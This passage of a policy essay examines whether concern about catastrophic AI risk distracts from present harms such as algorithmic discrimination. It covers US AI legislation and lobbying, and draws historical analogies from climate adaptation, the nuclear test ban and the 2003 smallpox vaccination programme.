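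Much the same happened in 2025. Bauer-Kahan held back a successor bill just before the legislature adjourned. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that objections from the technology industry helped to stop it. That year's bill on catastrophic risks had Anthropic's support and became law. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, two groups that had signed the 2024 veto letter opposed it, and CalChamber opposed it unless it was amended.

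Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic AI risk, also backed AB 2930, a bill against algorithmic discrimination. So at least some of the people whom SB 1047's opponents accused of ignoring discrimination were lobbying for a law against it.

### Vance in Paris and the fight over state laws

JD Vance, the American vice-president, gave an extreme version of the argument in his speech at the Paris summit in February 2025. He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future, and that when large companies ask for safety rules, people should ask whom the rules would benefit. Critics on the left had made the same charge of regulatory capture in 2023. But Vance's complaint about catastrophic risk was part of a complaint about regulation generally, and he also attacked European rules on privacy and online content, which deal with present harms.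 He made an exception for protecting children online, and he promised that AI would help workers.

The attempts to block state AI laws were also broad. The ten-year ban that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have covered laws on both present and catastrophic harms, and Congress left a ban out of its annual defence bill that December. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and his order cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a harmful one. Because that law addresses a present harm, the choice is hard to defend as a way of putting real harms first.

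Supporters of federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, have a better argument that building a different model for each of 50 states is costly, so the strictest state may in effect set the rule for all of them. Ng gave this reason in 2026 for supporting a White House plan for preemption. As he described the plan in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, states could still enforce general consumer protection laws and decide how their own agencies use AI. A state could therefore probably stop its police from arresting people based on a face-recognition match. Whether it could regulate private hiring software would depend on what Congress counted as a limit on AI development.

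According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the discussion after the Democrats' victory in November 2026 shifted from a federal cap on state regulation towards a federal minimum that states could exceed. The main frontier bills in Congress that December would have left stronger state laws in place.

The dispute spread to election spending. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors started Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million that favoured a single national AI policy. It soon targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on catastrophic risks. An affiliated group ran advertisements attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use, although one of Palantir's founders was a Leading the Future donor. The advertisements cited a present harm, but the groups opposed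 Bores because of his position on rules for frontier AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

### Sacks and the charge of capture

The venture capitalist David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. In September 2026, when Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown, Sacks, who had been Trump's "AI czar" and still advised him, told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Bolt (2026), in a friendly account titled *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, reported that Sacks asked the companies why they needed the government's permission to slow down.

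Meredith Whittaker had put much the same challenge to the executives in 2023. Part of the answer is that an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, so the companies may really need the government's permission.

As an alternative to a system of official approval, Sacks wanted product liability to discipline AI companies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. This is a more serious proposal than leaving everything to the companies, because it could compensate people whom AI harms today. But patients who never learn that software ranked them too low can't sue, and no company has enough money to compensate the victims of a pandemic. It is also odd for the argument to end in support for liability, which was one of the main things the industry had fought in SB 1047.

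The charge of regulatory capture can also lead to support for regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. Sacks, who repeated the charge against Amodei's proposals in November, agrees with Noah that the companies shouldn't write the law but disagrees about whether there should be one.

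### Who backed a rule

The table applies the test to specific measures. It doesn't cover everything these people have ever supported.

| Speaker | Position on frontier rules | Record on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Clegg | Regulate uses, not the technology | Asked for cooperation on elections; Meta later joined a voluntary agreement on election fakes |
| LeCun | Opposed | Named no specific rule in his 2023 remarks or his attacks on SB 1047 |
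| Gomez | Called extinction fears a distraction | Cohere signed a voluntary code |
| BCS | Wanted strong regulation of AI generally | Asked for a code of conduct and licensed professionals |
| Ng | Opposed SB 1047 | Backed a federal ban on fake reviews and a bill letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue |
| Andreessen | Opposed | Argued that existing law was enough |
| Lofgren | Opposed SB 1047 | Sponsored a federal privacy bill |
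| Newsom | Vetoed SB 1047, signed a narrower law in 2025 | Signed more than a dozen AI bills in 2024; vetoed a workers' bill in 2025 |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047 | Opposed AB 2930 |
| Vance | Opposed | Supported protecting children online, attacked European privacy and content rules |
| Sacks | Opposed official approval | Favoured product liability |

Ng backed up his preference for regulating applications by praising his two measures in August 2024, during the fight over SB 1047. Meta supported a 2025 law, signed by Trump, that requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, posted without consent. These measures offer real protection, but they mainly target people who abuse AI and the sites that host the results. Support was much rarer for bills like AB 2930, which would put duties on the companies that build or buy ordinary decision software. Such laws might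 have helped the Black patients whose needs a risk score underestimated.

### Whether the two groups belong together

Ethics researchers have mostly distanced themselves from these allies by grouping the accelerationists with the people who fear extinction. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that both groups' beliefs belong to one family of ideologies, a view close to Bender and Hanna's. Ethics researchers also want very different policies from the industry's. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute and more than 90 other groups answered Trump's plan for faster AI development with a rival plan that put workers and the public first.

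Some people who worry about catastrophe, in turn, treat everyone who calls extinction a distraction as a single camp. This is unfair, because researchers who study present harms and people in industry generally want different things from governments. Gebru and her co-authors asked in 2023 for transparency and accountability rules that would cost companies money, while Andreessen asked for almost no rules. The two groups do overlap on open models, where some researchers who study present harms share the industry's dislike of limits on release. Lofgren supported her case against SB 1047 with a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor, who writes the *AI Snake Oil* newsletter with Arvind Narayanan.

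Safety researchers have a stronger argument when they talk about effects. Michael Serazio argues that warnings of extinction can help the industry whether or not anyone intends it. If so, a sincere call to focus on real harms can help it too. CalChamber could use Lofgren's list of neglected harms because the list did not come with a bill to address them. A letter that criticised SB 1047 for ignoring discrimination and then asked the Senate to pass AB 2930 would have been much less useful to CalChamber.

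## Earlier disputes over distraction in climate, nuclear and security policy

People in other fields have argued about distraction for decades, long enough to see some of the results. Campaigners for lower greenhouse gas emissions worried that talk of living with climate change would weaken their cause. Opponents of nuclear weapons lost most of their followers after a treaty ended the tests that had contaminated milk. American health officials complained that preparing for a smallpox attack left them too few staff for tuberculosis and childhood vaccination. Each dispute involved a present harm and a larger one that might never come, but people did not always fear that attention to the larger harm would distract from the present one.

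### Adaptation to climate change

In climate policy, mitigation means cutting the emissions that cause warming, while adaptation means preparing for the effects, for example with sea walls or drought-resistant crops. Policymakers in the 1980s saw adaptation as an important option. Later, many people who wanted emission cuts avoided the subject, because a government that thought it could live with warming might do less to prevent it. *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007) called this reluctance a taboo. Al Gore opposed adaptation in his book *Earth in the Balance* but later came to support it, as Pielke noted in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*. Gore told The Economist that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention" but had changed his mind because poor countries needed help.

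These campaigners feared that work on nearer harms would take effort from the larger, later danger, which is the reverse of what AI ethics researchers fear. But Daniel Sarewitz, one of Pielke's co-authors, made a charge much like Buolamwini's. According to Mongabay's *Societies must adapt to global warming, mitigation alone is not the answer* (2007), he said an "obsession" with human effects on the climate had obscured the more important problem of making societies resilient, especially in poor regions.

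Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining "climate change"*, argued that the United Nations climate convention biased policy against adaptation by defining climate change as the change that people cause by altering the atmosphere. A village that floods every few years needs a better embankment whatever the cause, but under the convention only the extra flooding due to emissions counts as climate change.

The taboo on adaptation did not last. Pielke and colleagues wrote that by 2007 the UN's panel of climate scientists and the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, had put adaptation back on the agenda. The Paris Agreement of 2015 set goals for both adaptation and emissions. Governments that accepted adaptation therefore did not abandon efforts to cut emissions, although they might have cut them further if they had discussed nothing else.

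Pielke and Sarewitz had campaigned for adaptation since at least 2000, so they were not neutral observers of the taboo. Gore's admission is better evidence because he had been on the other side. It suggests that fear of distraction can do damage by leading people to oppose useful work. Pielke (2008), in *LA Times on Adaptation*, called the assumption that support for adaptation must reduce support for mitigation "insidious". If that assumption was wrong, people in flood-prone countries waited years for help because of a trade-off that did not exist. Anyone who asks AI researchers to stop talking about extinction, or about bias, similarly risks holding back useful work.

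### Experiments on solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Some critics fear that people who hear about a quick fix will stop supporting emission cuts. Researchers can test this directly, just as Hoes and Gilardi tested the effects of headlines about AI causing extinction.

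In 2016 Christine Merk and two colleagues reported an experiment with more than 650 people in Germany. Participants who had learned about particle spraying did more to offset emissions than those who had not, apparently because they saw the technology as a threat. In an American experiment that Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues published in 2019, however, participants worried less about climate change and supported emission cuts less when the researchers described geoengineering as a major solution. Support also fell when they described it as a likely disaster. Describing it as a small part of the answer had a weaker negative effect.

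The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether alarm helps or hurts. They also differ from the AI case because geoengineering gives people a reason to worry less about climate change, while a warning that AI may kill everyone gives no one a reason to think that the problem of biased hiring software will go away on its own.

### Whether people have a finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about the environment falls when another danger becomes prominent. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival hypothesis, that worry about one danger spreads to others. Research after the 2008 recession found that doubts about climate change grew with economic worries, which gave Weber's idea some support before the much harder test of the COVID-19 pandemic.

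Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, participants rated climate change as serious as they had before. Their average rating of its seriousness for themselves and their families, the fourth measure, fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

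The topics people wrote about changed much more. In the year before March 2020, 0.145 percent of British tweets with a location contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020 the share was 0.064 percent, less than half the earlier figure. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5 percent of the total, too few to explain the drop by diluting the share of climate tweets. Lockdown had also stopped the marches that prompted people to tweet.

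In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues found that as attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

Some evidence suggests that other crises do reduce worry about climate change. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, although the link weakened in 2021 and 2022. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. The British survey also can't show how worried people would have been without the pandemic. Large climate protests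 and the Australian wildfires took place between its two rounds and might otherwise have raised concern.

Both sides of the AI dispute could be partly right if public attention is limited but people's capacity for worry is not, because extinction stories may then displace other news without making readers worry less about present harms. But it took an event as large as the pandemic to halve discussion of climate change, and AI extinction has never come close to dominating public attention in that way.

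### Air pollution beside climate change

Some defenders of AI warnings say environmentalists don't have this dispute, since nobody accuses people who fear climate tipping points of distracting from the decline of birds. Grunewald, who looked for signs of distraction in Google searches, was not convinced by this comparison. Few environmentalists care only about immediate harms, and those few do complain that climate change gets all the attention. They may have a point, because air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide.

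Santosh Harish, an expert on air pollution whom Grunewald cites, did not think climate change had distracted from air pollution. By his account, rich countries took up climate change after they had brought air pollution under control, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution. Over three decades, air pollution's share of deaths fell worldwide and in richer countries, but not in the poorest. Grunewald points out that the improvement could have happened even if climate change had been a distraction.

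The two problems also share a remedy, since closing a coal-fired power station reduces both soot and carbon dioxide. AI has fewer remedies that work so well for both kinds of harm. Even with coal, a government can deal with the soot alone, because filters remove most of it but not the carbon dioxide, and people have less reason to complain about a power station once the air looks clean. The campaign against nuclear weapons ran into a similar difficulty.

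### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones, was turning up in wheat and milk. In *From Activism to Apathy*, Boyer (1984) describes how fear of this fallout fed a campaign whose leaders also wanted to prevent nuclear war. The largest American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), ran an advertisement that showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a little girl, above the line "Dr. Spock Is Worried."

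Here a documented harm helped people care about a catastrophic one. By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground. The campaigners had contributed to the treaty. Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chair, had carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, according to PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*.

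The movement then collapsed surprisingly quickly. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in spring 1964, and it disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent by 1965.

Meanwhile both superpowers went on building weapons. The physicist Bernard Feld later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but an "arms-control disaster". Boyer notes that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, some with bombs fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison exaggerates the increase, because the earlier period included the temporary halt in testing. But it still shows that the treaty changed where tests took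 place much more than it limited them.

Boyer gives several reasons why people stopped paying attention to nuclear weapons. The treaty and later agreements made the danger seem smaller. With tests now underground, television had nothing to film and parents had no reason to worry about fallout in milk. Enthusiasm for nuclear power made atomic energy seem less threatening, and strategists assured the public that the threat of retaliation would keep the peace. The Vietnam War then became the main concern of both the news and the peace movement.

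The Vietnam War's effect on SANE is unusually well documented. At a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item 9 on a long agenda otherwise about Vietnam and related matters. According to the minutes, the board recognised that nuclear issues still needed attention but decided that Vietnam "must receive the major emphasis until the war is ended". SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name in 1969. In a poll that year, 63 percent of Americans listed Vietnam among the country's most important problems, and 2 percent listed nuclear war. The AI dispute has no comparable record in which people with limited time explained what they were setting aside and why.

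Some activists objected at the time. The physicist David Inglis wrote in 1967 that preoccupation with Vietnam was hindering work to prevent a far more devastating nuclear war. He was reversing the usual distraction argument by saying that a war already killing thousands of people was drawing attention away from a possible catastrophe. Few would now say that the peace movement should have ignored Vietnam, so it can be right to work on one problem even when doing so takes attention from another.

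It is harder to tell how much of the decline came from the treaty. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* dates the 16 percent figure to 1964, not 1965. If that is right, most of the fall came before the major escalation in Vietnam in February 1965, which points towards the treaty. But relations with the Soviet Union had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Boyer accepts that some of the relief was reasonable, as it would be if the risk of war had fallen.

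The movement's recovery fits Boyer's explanation, since it came when a visible harm had returned and a competing cause had ended. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* says that campaigning resumed in the late 1970s, when contamination from nuclear power plants revived public fears, the end of the Vietnam War freed peace groups, and the Cold War grew tense again. These changes came at about the same time, so nobody can say which mattered most.

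### Smallpox vaccination after September 2001

American officials later let preparations for a possible catastrophe displace routine work, as AI ethics researchers fear will happen with AI. Smallpox kills about 30 percent of the people who catch it, but the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and then the anthrax letters, the US government feared that terrorists or a hostile state might have obtained the virus. In December 2002 President Bush announced a vaccination programme, though he said he had no information that an attack was imminent.

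The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, planned to vaccinate volunteers in two stages, first health workers and then other health staff, police officers and firefighters. This account comes from GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors, and the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*.

| Plan or result | Number of people |
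|---|---|
| Expert advisers' first recommendation, June 2002 | Up to 20,000 |
| Target for the first stage | 500,000 in 30 days |
| Target for the second stage | Up to 10 million |
| Vaccinated after ten weeks, by 4 April 2003 | 31,297 |
| Number the CDC later said might be enough | 50,000 |
| Vaccinated by the end of 2004 | Fewer than 40,000 |

Many health workers refused the vaccine because it had known dangers and nobody had explained to them why an attack was likely. Reports of heart inflammation and fatal heart attacks among people who received it made them more reluctant. The programme therefore vaccinated few people, but local health departments still had to plan for larger numbers, train staff and run clinics.

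Before the programme began, three physicians and public health researchers, Sidel, Gould and Cohen (2002), warned in *Bioterrorism Preparedness* that preparing for bioterrorism could undermine efforts to prevent other serious threats, including new infectious diseases and pollution. After the programme stalled, Cohen, Gould and Sidel (2004) argued in *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness* that such preparations had caused deaths and illness and wasted public health resources "without evidence of benefit". Sidel and Levy (2004) wrote in *Terrorism "Preparedness"* that public health workers had moved to smallpox vaccination from posts where people needed them.

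Local officials could often name the work they had dropped for smallpox planning. According to the National Academies, health departments reported delaying childhood vaccinations, cancelling family planning clinics and cutting tobacco control. Seattle was fighting its worst tuberculosis outbreak in 30 years. CBS News' *Smallpox Planning Vs. Polio Shots?* quoted the city's public health director, Alonzo Plough, as saying that smallpox planning had "forced trade-offs in everything we do".

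In a March 2003 survey by the association of county and city health officials, 79 percent of local agencies said smallpox work had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. The smallpox programme therefore competed with the work most similar to it, as well as with routine care. An epidemiologist planning how to detect an anthrax attack, for example, was an obvious person to move to smallpox.

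Falling state tax revenues also contributed to these losses, and Sidel and Levy themselves blamed Seattle's outbreak on budget cuts as well as the diversion of staff. The historians Markowitz and Rosner found that, across the country, state financial crises and the federal government's turn towards smallpox and Iraq had together reduced the early gains from bioterrorism money. The officials who answered surveys wanted more funding, which gave them a reason to stress the burden. Comparing childhood vaccination rates in the eight states that gave about half of the smallpox vaccinations with rates elsewhere would help to separate these causes.

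Defenders of the spending answered that it would strengthen public health generally, and they had some evidence. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes a "brief surge" of laboratory spending after 2001. Many of about 2,000 laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and began to offer molecular tests that identify strains of a disease. When mpox, which is related to smallpox, spread in the United States in 2022, officials used a vaccine that the government had helped develop against smallpox.

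These benefits came mostly from the wider bioterrorism budget, not the 2003 vaccination drive. A laboratory that can identify anthrax can also identify salmonella, but a nurse who spends a month vaccinating colleagues against smallpox adds little lasting capacity. A committee of experts quoted in the National Academies' *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) was alarmed that officials had diverted some of the new money from general infrastructure to preparing for a single disease. In *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations*, Watson, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017) argued that Ebola and Zika had shown the need to keep funding general capacity.

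### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Smallpox planning displaced other work because the same people had to do both jobs quickly while their budgets shrank. Parts of government face a similar problem with AI, especially where a small team covers the whole subject. But catastrophic risks and documented harms mostly require different specialists, and work on them has drawn on different donors. Displacement would be more likely if a government cut an agency's budget and then ordered it to test every new frontier model within weeks.

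As with laboratories and vaccination drives, AI spending varies in how easily it can be put to other uses. An AI agency that invests in engineers, secure computers and legal powers to inspect software can later use them to examine a faulty benefits system. One that spends all its money on a test for a single danger will have much less to offer people harmed by that system.

SANE gave up most of its nuclear work because its members cared about both causes and had time for only one. Few AI organisations are in that position, since most groups that campaign against biased software have never worked on extinction risk. They can lose a hearing or a grant to groups that do, but their staff are unlikely to leave to work on extinction risk themselves. An organisation such as Encode, which has campaigned on both risk-scoring software and catastrophic risk, could face the same choice as SANE.

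The loss of public pressure that followed the test ban has no close parallel in AI so far, because no law or treaty has removed AI's most visible harms. If such a loss comes, it will probably hurt people who warn of catastrophe more than their critics, because reports of chatbot users' suicides did more than extinction warnings to interest the public in regulation. Companies might make chatbots safer for teenagers and stop their agents from breaking into other firms' computers, while continuing to build more powerful systems. Many voters could then conclude that the danger had passed, as many Americans did when the bomb tests moved underground.
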